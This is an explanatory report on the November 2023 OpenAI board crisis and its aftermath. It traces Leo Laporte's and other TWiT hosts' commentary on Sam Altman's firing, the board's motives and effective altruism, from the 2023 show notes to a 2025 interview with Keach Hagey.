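# Leo Laporte's commentary on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

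## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were set to leave the board. The affair dominated the technology press for a week and took up a good deal of airtime on TWiT, a podcast network based in Petaluma, California. Leo Laporte, an American broadcaster who had covered computers on radio and television since the early 1990s, founded TWiT in 2005 and still owns it. The network is named after its flagship Sunday show, This Week in Tech, and also produces weekly shows on narrower subjects such as Microsoft, Google and computer security.

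Much of what people argued about on those shows turns on how OpenAI was set up, and the setup was unusual.

### The company and its board

OpenAI's founders created it in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, OpenAI and Microsoft may have defined it in their contract as a product that generates $100 billion in profits.

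In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit kept control and that returns to investors and employees were capped, with each investor negotiating the cap in advance. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at a time, and only directors without a stake could vote on matters where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain excerpted in a critique of OpenAI's later restructuring, ranked the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

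Directors of an ordinary company answer, directly or indirectly, to its shareholders. OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to "humanity", not to investors or employees, according to Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* So in principle they could make a decision that cost investors a lot of money if they believed the mission called for it.

Microsoft had the most to lose of any investor. It had pledged as much as $13 billion, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and owned a minority stake in the for-profit arm, but it had no seat on the board.

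OpenAI's board had six members. Three were from the company: Altman, co-founder and president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When OpenAI announced Toner's appointment, it praised her expertise in AI policy and called the choice an advance in its dedication to safe deployment (OpenAI, 2021).

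Four directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, removed Altman. OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of directors to remove a fellow director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. Three other directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left earlier in 2023. If they had stayed, the board would have had nine members, and four votes would not have been a majority.

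### Which directors had ties to effective altruism

Two of those four had well-documented ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's future, and regards advanced AI as one source of it. Many effective altruists were therefore among the most vocal advocates of restraint in AI development. DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023) contrasts them with the "effective accelerationists", who hold that AI will not kill everyone and that developers should move faster.

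The movement's reputation was low that month because of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had professed devotion to it and given it money. He was awaiting sentencing for defrauding customers of FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange. Within days of Altman's firing, Fortune (2023) compared the two men, but acknowledged that OpenAI's case was "more complicated".

Toner had headed Effective Altruism Melbourne, according to DailyAI. The Daily Beast reported that McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill, the philosopher who helped found the movement. DailyAI lists her seat under Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre, but this is probably the same post. Both women also served on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research body that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

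The evidence linking directors other than Toner and McCauley to effective altruism is thin. The news site Semafor named D'Angelo as a third director with "deep ties" to the movement. Obsolete examined the basis for this claim and found little beyond two connections to Dustin Moskovitz, whose money funds much of the movement's work on AI safety. D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his software company, Asana. None of the long-standing effective altruists whom Obsolete asked considered D'Angelo one of them. The movement's main online forum contained 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo. Forum mentions are a crude measure of anyone's beliefs, but the absence of any for D'Angelo is hard to reconcile with deep ties.

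Semafor described Sutskever's views on AI as generally sympathetic to effective altruism. Obsolete replied that the same would be true of anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction, including Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking. That seems right, since worry about existential risk is much older and more widespread than effective altruism.

Shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesman told the news site VentureBeat, "None of our board members are effective altruists", a statement that The Daily Beast reprinted. That claim is very hard to defend for Toner and McCauley, and both The Daily Beast and Obsolete rejected it. But The Daily Beast overstated the connection when it linked all the remaining directors to the movement. The evidence supports Fortune's count of "at least two".

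### From the firing to the return

Altman learned of the decision on a video call at about midday, California time, on Friday 17 November, minutes before it took effect. In *OpenAI announces leadership transition*, OpenAI (2023) then said that a board review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", that this had hindered the directors in doing their job, and that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. The announcement gave no example of anything Altman had hidden or misstated. People have disputed the board's reasons ever since. Toner, testifying by video in a 2026 trial that Newsday covered, cited "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause.

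The same announcement named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chairman, though he was supposed to stay on as an employee and report to the new chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers left too. Microsoft had about a minute's warning before the news went public, according to TheWrap's *More Than 500 OpenAI Employees Call for Company Board to Resign*.

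Over the weekend, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital worked to get Altman back, as did Murati, whom the directors had chosen to replace him. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits her with championing the effort to reinstate both Altman and Brockman during her two days in charge. On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, but the talks failed. Late that night, the board told employees that he would not be returning and appointed a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.

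Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced almost at once that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to run a new AI research group, and that any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them could have a job there. He told interviewers on Monday that Microsoft would back Altman wherever Altman ended up. Testifying at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, Nadella denied having demanded Altman's reinstatement. He described the hiring plan as a contingency, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Microsoft's job offer allowed OpenAI's staff to threaten to leave without risking unemployment.

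On Monday 20 November, employees put that threat in an open letter to the board. They said they would "imminently" quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company" by how they handled the firing, and of lacking "the competence to oversee OpenAI".

Counts of the signatures, which included Murati's, vary mostly because people kept signing. About 500 employees had signed when the letter first appeared, and more than 700 of roughly 770 had signed by Monday afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, which cited other outlets. The Irish Times, carrying a Financial Times story, put the total at 747 of 770, or 97 percent, by the end of the day. TWiT's *Sunglasses For Your Whiskey* (2023), the notes for that Wednesday's episode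 of its Microsoft show Windows Weekly, gives the figure as 95 percent.

The most surprising name on the letter was Sutskever's. Press reports had cast him as the leader of the move against Altman, and Fortune (2023) cited anonymous accounts of a quarrel between the two men over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit harm to the public. Just before the letter came out, Sutskever wrote on X, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He promised to do everything he could to reunite the company but did not say he would leave the board. Staff had been pressing him all weekend to change sides, according to people the Financial Times interviewed.

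That left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, who were still holding out on Monday night. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times that the board was ready to test whether employees would really leave. But pressure on the three was growing. Investors were exploring legal action. Customers had begun asking rival AI companies such as Anthropic and Cohere about alternatives, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, publicly offered to match the salary of any OpenAI researcher who sent in a CV. The three also could not be sure that Shear would stay. On his first day, Vinod Khosla, an early investor, called on him to quit, and Shear himself threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. Late in the evening Anna Makanju, a vice-president, wrote to staff that "intense discussions" were under way and would resume in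 the morning.

On the night of Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced on X "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive, as 404 Media's *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'* reported. It was already Wednesday in Europe, which is why DW's *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023) and some other accounts give the date as 22 November. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the firing to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs. Shear, who had been chief executive for two days, wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result".

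Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at this stage, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

Altman formally returned as CEO on Wednesday 29 November, completing an earlier agreement in principle, according to *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* (Metz, 2023). In messages to staff that day, Altman and Taylor confirmed the three-member board, returned Murati to her old post, gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board and promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will" and hoped to keep working with him. Altman also wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

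In December a committee of Taylor and Summers chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. The firm concluded in March 2024 that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal", and on 8 March OpenAI (2024) announced that he would rejoin the board with three new directors. The corporate structure that had made the firing possible lasted until 28 October 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and weigh the interests of everyone it affects as well as its shareholders.

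## What TWiT broadcast during the crisis

Guest hosts filled in for Leo Laporte on This Week in Tech, TWiT's flagship show, on all three Sundays after Altman's firing. Laporte spoke on four of the network's other shows that week, at least three of which covered OpenAI. An opinion voiced "on TWiT" in November 2023 may therefore well be someone else's.

| Date | Episode | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 19 Nov | This Week in Tech 954 | Devindra Hardawar (host), Anthony Ha, Alex Lindsay, Paris Martineau |
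| 21 Nov | MacBreak Weekly 896 | Leo Laporte, Alex Lindsay, Andy Ihnatko, Jason Snell |
| 21 Nov | Security Now 949 | Steve Gibson, Leo Laporte |
| 22 Nov | Windows Weekly 856 | Leo Laporte, Paul Thurrott, Richard Campbell |
| 22 Nov | This Week in Google 743 | Leo Laporte, Jeff Jarvis, Ant Pruitt, Paris Martineau |
| 26 Nov | This Week in Tech 955 | Iain Thomson (host), Harry McCracken, Robert Ballecer, Doc Rock |
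| 29 Nov | Windows Weekly 857 | Mikah Sargent, Paul Thurrott, Richard Campbell |
| 29 Nov | This Week in Google 744 | Jason Howell, Jeff Jarvis, Paris Martineau, Ant Pruitt |
| 29 Nov | Security Now 950 | Steve Gibson, Ant Pruitt |
| 3 Dec | This Week in Tech 956 | Jason Howell (host) |

The two Tuesday dates are slightly uncertain. TWiT normally records Security Now and its Apple show, MacBreak Weekly, on Tuesdays, but podcast directories date both episodes 22 November. If the usual schedule held, these were the only episodes in the table on which Laporte spoke while Altman was still out of OpenAI. The topic list in TWiT's *MacBreak Weekly 896* (2023) includes OpenAI but gives no one's opinion. The Security Now entry from TWiT (2023) credits Laporte as a host and does not mention OpenAI.

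OpenAI had announced Altman's return by the time Laporte recorded Windows Weekly and This Week in Google on Wednesday 22 November. He missed the following week's episodes of both shows and of Security Now, and was back on This Week in Google in early December.

For the four episodes that dealt most directly with the crisis (954, 955, Windows Weekly 856 and This Week in Google 743), this report relies on TWiT's notes, clip descriptions and summaries, not transcripts. These show who took part and what was on the agenda, but they give individual hosts' opinions only for Windows Weekly. TWiT's transcripts need checking in any case because they are made by software. For example, the opening of *Windows Weekly 857 Transcript* (2023) gives Paul Thurrott's name as "Paul THO Rotten".

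### Laporte, Thurrott and Campbell on Windows Weekly

Thurrott, a journalist who has covered Microsoft for decades, and Campbell, a software developer and podcaster, discuss the company with Laporte each week. TWiT's *The OpenAI CEO Drama*, a written summary of their 22 November episode, attributes a different position to each of the three.

Laporte sided more with the board and, according to the summary, shared the directors' worries about developing AGI safely and without interference from big technology companies. Thurrott thought commercialization was inevitable and was cautiously optimistic that Microsoft could balance ethics and profit better than a company like Google. Campbell faulted the directors for carrying out their ideals so badly.

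Campbell's criticism is compatible with Laporte's sympathy, because a person can share the board's aims and still think it bungled the firing. Laporte and Thurrott disagreed more sharply over whether a company like Microsoft should have much influence on AGI. The three also discussed whether AGI posed an existential threat that would justify such precautions. They agreed that Microsoft would probably benefit, because OpenAI depended on its Azure cloud service.

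The summary contains one direct quotation from Laporte: "If AGI is not on the horizon, then Microsoft absolutely should take over." This considerably qualifies his support for the board, because it makes the case for an independent board depend on AGI being close. If AGI was far off, OpenAI was a software company with a valuable product, and Laporte saw no reason to keep Microsoft from running it. He did not say there whether he thought AGI was close, and TWiT described the hosts as uncertain about this.

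TWiT labels this summary "Created using AI, edited by humans", and it has at least one factual slip, describing the board as ousted although Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. The quotation is probably close to what Laporte said, but the statement that he "aligned more" with the board is a paraphrase, which can easily lose a joke or a qualification. The summary is reasonable evidence of which way he leaned that day, but poor evidence of how strongly he felt or why he thought the directors had acted.

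In the episode's notes, TWiT listed "No matter what happens, Microsoft wins" as the key takeaway and "Nothing changed" as the wrong takeaway. TWiT didn't attribute either line to anyone, so neither counts as Laporte's opinion.

Doc Searls reached a similar conclusion on FLOSS Weekly, TWiT's show about open-source software. He argued the board had in effect handed OpenAI to Microsoft, according to TWiT's *Hosts Debate Implications of OpenAI CEO Drama*, another summary that software drafted and people edited. Searls worried that commercial incentives would undermine openness. His co-host, Dan Lynch, thought losing Altman had put the company's openness at risk. Lynch's view is a little odd, since Altman was running OpenAI when it stopped publishing how its leading models worked. Both hosts hoped the turmoil would give more open and ethical companies a chance.

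### Was it a fight over safety?

OpenAI had not said what Altman was supposed to have hidden, so journalists and podcasters looked for a motive. Many settled on a disagreement about how fast to develop AI. Hardawar's panel discussed this on 19 November, while Altman was still negotiating. The episode's notes, TWiT's *Waiting For the Pope Smoke* (2023), list a debate over "the board's goals to slow down AI development" and Altman's push for progress, along with speculation about an 8 p.m. deadline for settling who would lead the company.

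The MacBreak Weekly list opens with "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", an article that Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel published in The Atlantic the same Sunday. Hao and Warzel described the firing as the culmination of a long struggle between two camps at OpenAI. One wanted to turn the research into products quickly, and the other feared that AI could threaten humanity and wanted much more caution. They reported that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had widened the split. By their account, the directors acted, at least in part, to protect OpenAI's mission.

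People inside OpenAI disputed that reading almost at once. On Saturday 18 November, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He called it a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote on X that he had checked the reasons before taking the job and that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety.

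These denials are only modest evidence against the safety explanation. Neither man had taken part in the decision, and Shear's threat to resign suggests that he did not feel fully informed. A director could also have been worried about safety but voted to remove Altman because his reports to the board were unreliable. Still, the denials are reason enough to treat the safety explanation in that first week as a plausible inference rather than an established fact.

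A week later TWiT published a more specific version. Its description of a clip from Thomson's episode of 26 November refers to corporate drama over "the board's concerns with the company's advanced AI capabilities", which presents a contested explanation as fact. The agenda in *Marmite or Nothing* (2023), TWiT's notes for the full episode, is worded more carefully and lists only "Speculation over what caused the OpenAI board member revolt". But the agenda is also imprecise, since one item describes Elon Musk suing Twitter's shareholders, while the linked article is about his company X suing the campaign group Media Matters.

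The clip description probably reflects reports of a research project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). Reuters reported on 22 November that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The system could solve some school-level mathematics problems. A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that the research had played no part in Altman's removal.

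The breakthrough explanation had the weakest support of those circulating that week. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the directors did not cite a breakthrough when they announced their decision. TWiT's *Giant Red Ties* (2023), the notes for This Week in Google on 29 November, lists an article reporting that OpenAI had made an AI breakthrough before the firing. Laporte was absent from that episode.

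### The articles on the This Week in Google list

This Week in Google covered much more than Google by 2023, and TWiT has since renamed it Intelligent Machines. Laporte's co-hosts on 22 November were Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor; Ant Pruitt, a photographer and TWiT producer; and Paris Martineau, a reporter at The Information, a subscription news site that had been breaking stories about the crisis. TWiT's *TWiG Clip* (2023) confirms that all four discussed the firing and the rehiring. Martineau had also been on Hardawar's panel three days earlier (TWiT, 2023), before the outcome was known.

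TWiT's *The Whole Muffin* (2023), the notes for the episode of 8 November, includes an item on academics who worried that AI chief executives such as Altman had too much unilateral control. The board fired Altman nine days after that episode.

TWiT's *Competitive Pantomime* (2023), the notes for the 22 November episode, lists articles that give several competing accounts of the crisis. The list opens with Martineau's own article, "From King to Exile to King Again", which TWiT calls "Paris' OpenAI deep dive". Its headline is about Altman's fall and return, and doesn't imply that the directors were right or wrong. The list also includes Sutskever's public apology. He did not withdraw the accusation about candour, although the apology is sometimes taken as an admission that the board had no good reason to act.

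#### Altman's quarrel with Toner

Another item on the list is headlined "Altman Argued With OpenAI Board Member Toner Before Ouster". The argument, which The New York Times reported on 21 November, was over *Decoding Intentions*, a paper Helen Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

The paper is about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. Its main idea is the costly signal, an action that shows good faith because someone who did not mean it would lose by taking it. One example compares OpenAI with its rival Anthropic. The paper presents Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, as a costly signal of restraint, and associates the release of ChatGPT with "frantic corner-cutting" elsewhere in the industry.

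Altman complained to Toner that the paper criticized OpenAI's safety work while praising a competitor's. According to the Times, he told colleagues that criticism from a director could damage the company, particularly while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Senior OpenAI figures, including Sutskever, then discussed whether she should leave the board. Within weeks, Sutskever voted with her to remove Altman.

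The story supports at least three views of the board's motives. One is that the directors wanted to slow AI down, which fits the paper in which a sitting director had criticized the race that ChatGPT set off. Another is that the firing was part of a power struggle, since the talk of removing Toner gave her reason to act against Altman before he acted against her.

The third view is about honesty, and Toner later endorsed it. In a May 2024 interview, she said that after the paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, a claim that Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, put in the headline. Toner has an obvious interest in defending her decision, but her explanation fits the board's original accusation better than the other two do, and it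 helps explain why directors who had not quarrelled with Altman over the paper voted with her. None of this was public when Laporte and his co-hosts discussed the affair.

#### Thompson's argument about structure

In "OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain", published on Monday 20 November and also on the This Week in Google list, Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, put more weight on OpenAI's nonprofit structure than on anyone's motives. He argued that this structure was the underlying mistake. OpenAI needed enormous amounts of computing power, and therefore money from investors who had no say over its board. The investors' interests and the board's mission were likely to conflict eventually, and the investors had no way to protect themselves when that happened.

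On this view, it matters less whether the directors feared AGI, distrusted Altman or panicked. A board that answered to shareholders would have found it much harder to dismiss a successful chief executive without explanation. Thompson concluded that a profit-making corporation was the better way to organize such a company. He also faulted the individuals involved. Stratechery's *November 2023* (2023), an index of that month's articles, describes a follow-up as covering "the problematic board".

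Thompson explains why the firing was possible, but not why it happened on 17 November. He also assumes that a board's job is to protect investors, an assumption OpenAI's founders had rejected when they gave control to a nonprofit. Someone who shared Laporte's worry about corporate control of AGI could accept Thompson's description of the structure and still think the structure was right.

Part of the article was out of date by the time it reached the show. Thompson wrote it when Altman and Brockman were on their way to Microsoft and most of OpenAI's staff seemed ready to follow. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so Thompson argued that it had in effect acquired the company for nothing. By Wednesday Altman was going back to OpenAI, which remained Microsoft's partner instead of being absorbed. Another headline on the list called this "one of best possible outcomes" for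 Microsoft.

### Effective altruism in the episode notes

TWiT's published agendas, article lists and summaries for the November episodes do not mention effective altruism by name, although it was in the news at the time. Articles covered Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement. In 404 Media's *OpenAI, Harry Potter Fanfic, and Hackers Who Gamble*, a podcast from that week, the hosts discussed Shear's appearance as a character in a Harry Potter fan fiction that they described as a recruiting tool for effective altruists.

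The hosts may well have talked about effective altruism anyway, since MacBreak Weekly alone ran for two hours and twenty minutes and its published list has only eight topics. But these notes give no basis for saying that Laporte blamed or defended the movement in November 2023.

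## Laporte's later judgment of the board and of effective altruism

Laporte discussed the firing at length on 2 April 2025, on Intelligent Machines, the renamed This Week in Google. His guest was Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter whose biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, was due out the next month. The Journal had printed an excerpt about the firing five days earlier, and Laporte's staff booked her over the weekend. Jeff Jarvis was there as usual, and Richard Campbell of Windows Weekly stood in for Paris Martineau. TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 813 transcript* (2025) is machine-generated and at one point has Hagey's first name as "Keith", but it records what each person said at some length, so it is much better evidence of their opinions than the 2023 show notes.

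### Hagey's account of the firing

Hagey separated long-running causes from ones that arose shortly before the vote. One long-running cause was a fight over board seats. For about a year, she said, Altman had rejected every candidate the board proposed and suggested one of his friends instead. He had no equity in OpenAI but held the real power there, and the directors felt a board filled with his friends could not oversee him.

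Sutskever's later testimony is compatible with this. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* similarly says that the board had arguably tilted away from corporate interests by the time of the firing. If so, a single new appointment could have decided whether Altman kept his job.

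The directors also believed that Altman had misled them about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint deployment safety board, a panel that reviewed products before release. According to Hagey, Altman sometimes failed to mention that something had gone wrong, or said the panel had approved things that it had not. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an account on DeepLearning.AI's website, reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. It also reports that he did not mention that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. These details probably come from Hagey's own reporting, so they add detail to her account but do not corroborate it.

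The directors had also assumed that the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, belonged to OpenAI. Altman owned it personally, and Hagey said it took the board months to learn this from him and his executives. His ownership troubled the directors because he had told Congress he had no financial stake in the company. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund, which addresses the worry about money but not the complaint that he had withheld information from the board.

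Shortly before the vote, two executives brought evidence about Altman to the outside directors. Sutskever gave them a list of dozens of instances of alleged lying or toxic behaviour, and Hagey found that most of it came from screenshots of Mira Murati's Slack messages. Murati also talked to the directors at length. She said Altman's method was to say whatever got him what he wanted and, if that failed, to try to undermine the person in his way.

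Murati had a separate complaint about Greg Brockman, who would "crash into people's projects". When staff asked her to stop him, he went over her head to Altman. Hagey gave this as the reason the directors also took Brockman off the board.

Laporte found it "weird" that Murati had supplied this evidence, replaced Altman and then defended him. Part of the explanation may be that she had already made the same criticisms to Altman's face and, as Hagey put it, did not think of them as a huge revelation. She could also have considered him a manipulative manager without wanting the company to collapse over it.

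### Laporte's verdict

Hagey's reporting seems to have made Laporte take the matter more seriously. He told her it was "a lot more than I thought" and that Altman "really did lie to the board a lot". He said the board existed to protect a nonprofit's mission, even from Altman. Hagey agreed, but called the mission "pie in the sky" and said a duty to humanity was hard to interpret.

After she left, Laporte said more bluntly that Altman had been lying to the directors "outright", and added, "If I were on that board I would have been just as upset".

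In November 2023 Laporte had tied the case for an independent board to whether AGI was on the horizon. By April 2025 he was undecided about AGI, and told Jarvis and Campbell, who both dismissed it, that he had once agreed with them but was less sure the more he used the tools. His sympathy for the directors no longer depended on whether AGI was coming. A board that cannot believe its chief executive has a problem whether or not the company is building AGI. Laporte did not say he would have voted to fire Altman, though, and "upset" is a weaker claim than that.

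Laporte also called the directors' public explanation "ridiculously vague". Campbell agreed that the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, but said the board "should have been more direct on why he was let go". Jarvis was more forgiving. He thought the directors were stuck because they could have killed the company.

The board's vagueness was damaging because it left employees and investors to guess. The directors may have had a reason to be vague that nobody on the show raised. Much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they had just put in charge, and publishing it would have exposed her. Sutskever was worried enough about leaks to send his memo by disappearing email.

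Two of the claims Laporte made in the board's favour need correcting. One is that Altman had not told the directors before announcing what the transcript renders as "chat, gpt4". Earlier in the same episode, Hagey had said that the board saw an early demonstration of GPT-4 before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two statements could both be true, since a demonstration is not notice of a launch, but Laporte almost certainly meant ChatGPT. According to the newsletter Transformer, Toner had said in May 2024 that Altman did not inform the board of that launch. Laporte's show listed a Bloomberg article about her claim that week, according to TWiT's *Giggle Pants and Chortle Skorts* (2024). His point stands once the product's name is corrected, though it may be less damning than it sounds, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview and did not expect it to become a hit.

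Laporte's other claim is less accurate. He suggested that the board had ousted Altman partly over the move towards making OpenAI, or some of it, for-profit. "I actually don't think that that is totally true," Hagey answered, because the for-profit subsidiary already existed. But she accepted that OpenAI was behaving more and more like a startup that had to ship quickly. When they spoke, OpenAI was trying to convert to a more conventional for-profit company, and Laporte may have mistakenly placed that later dispute in 2023.

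### How much effective altruism mattered

Laporte brought up effective altruism by retelling a story from Hagey's book. A few weeks before the firing, the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman about the influence of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. As Laporte retold it, Thiel said effective altruists had taken over half the company, and Altman dismissed the warning.

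Laporte was unsympathetic to effective altruism. He said in passing that Jarvis had explained on earlier shows "why effective altruists aren't really altruistic". He said effective altruists had started out wanting to end global poverty, which nobody could object to, and had then changed their goal. Hagey said the new goal was to prevent existential risk from AI. She explained the utilitarian reasoning that far more people will live in the future than are alive now, so protecting future people does the most good. Laporte asked, on behalf of people alive today, "Are you not worried about us?"

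Effective altruists would dispute both of these points. Part of the movement works on AI, but its donors still give hundreds of millions of dollars a year to malaria prevention and other global health programmes. And a catastrophe that wiped out humanity would kill everyone now living, so a person can give very high priority to preventing it without giving future generations any weight. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, two researchers associated with the movement, argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting benefits to people alive now, already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

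That reply works only if the risk is reasonably large and people can do something about it. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion would have to count future generations to justify making it a priority. So the disagreement with Laporte is partly about ethics, but much of it is about how dangerous AI is.

Jarvis doubted the danger altogether, saying he was "not a believer" that AGI would happen. He complained that people had mangled the word "safety", which could mean either preventing harms that language models cause now or protecting humanity from machines centuries from now. He associated the second meaning with TESCREAL, an acronym critics use for a group of futurist movements that includes effective altruism. He asked Hagey which kind of safety people at OpenAI had been worried about.

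Hagey admitted she struggled to pin this down. Altman had once told her, in her paraphrase, that AI safety meant a world that was better with AI than without it. Laporte thought this was "a bit of a Zuckerberg answer", like the claim that connecting the world makes everything better on balance.

Hagey said that effective altruism "was not a driving force" on the board, but that fear of AGI had influenced how the directors behaved. She traced this fear to the GPT-4 demonstration, where they watched the model pass an Advanced Placement biology exam, a university-level test for American school students. It made them think that AGI might come sooner than they had expected and that their own jobs were important, so they became less willing to tolerate a chief executive who they felt was lying to them.

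This seems the best available answer. Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman by themselves, and the evidence tying the other two directors to effective altruism is weak. The complaints about Altman would also make sense to a director who had never heard of the movement.

Parts of Sutskever's deposition do lend some support to Thiel's side. He recalled that after the firing, executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. He said Toner replied that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. He also described a proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles.

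This account is one man's recollection two years later, and he had abandoned the side he describes. It is evidence of what the directors were willing to do after firing Altman, but offers little evidence of why they fired him. Still, it suggests that Toner took literally the requirement in OpenAI's own documents to put the mission above the company.

The movement may have contributed in another way that neither Hagey nor Laporte mentioned. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that unease about effective altruism had grown inside OpenAI after a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. Some of it centred on Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement's causes. If executives wanted her out partly for that reason, the movement's bad reputation helped start the quarrel over her seat, which deepened the directors' distrust of Altman.

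### Testing the verdict on Altman's honesty

The published findings of WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing, partly support both Laporte and Campbell. According to OpenAI's summary, the firing resulted from a loss of trust, and the board's original statement accurately described its reasons. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and Bret Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that they had "acted in good faith", as OODAloop (2024) reported. But the firm found that they had acted hastily, without warning key stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. These findings go further than Campbell's criticism, which was only about what the board told the public.

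The summary does not state whether Altman lied. "Loss of trust" could result from deliberate deception or from a series of misunderstandings. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" is weak evidence against the board, because directors can have good reasons for a decision they are not forced to make. OpenAI did not publish a full report, and Taylor and Larry Summers, who oversaw the review, got their board seats through the deal that brought Altman back.

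WilmerHale also concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. This is strong evidence against the theory that the directors fired Altman to slow AI down. It fits more easily with Hagey's account, in which the directors objected to false reports about safety reviews. A lawyer could reasonably classify those reports as an honesty issue even if a director who feared AGI could reasonably consider them a safety problem.

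Toner and McCauley, the two directors with ties to effective altruism, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept these claims, and that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

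Toner's other statements have been fairly consistent. She told an interviewer that month that Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation when the board raised a concern. After years of this, all four directors had concluded that "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", Fortune (2024) reported. Two years later, she testified in the Musk trial about a pattern involving "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026).

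Sutskever's evidence is more mixed than the headlines about it. His 52-page memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he stood by the memo at the trial in May 2026. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence for about a year. In his deposition, he described a less methodical process. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least that long, and that he compiled the memo when the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, asked for screenshots.

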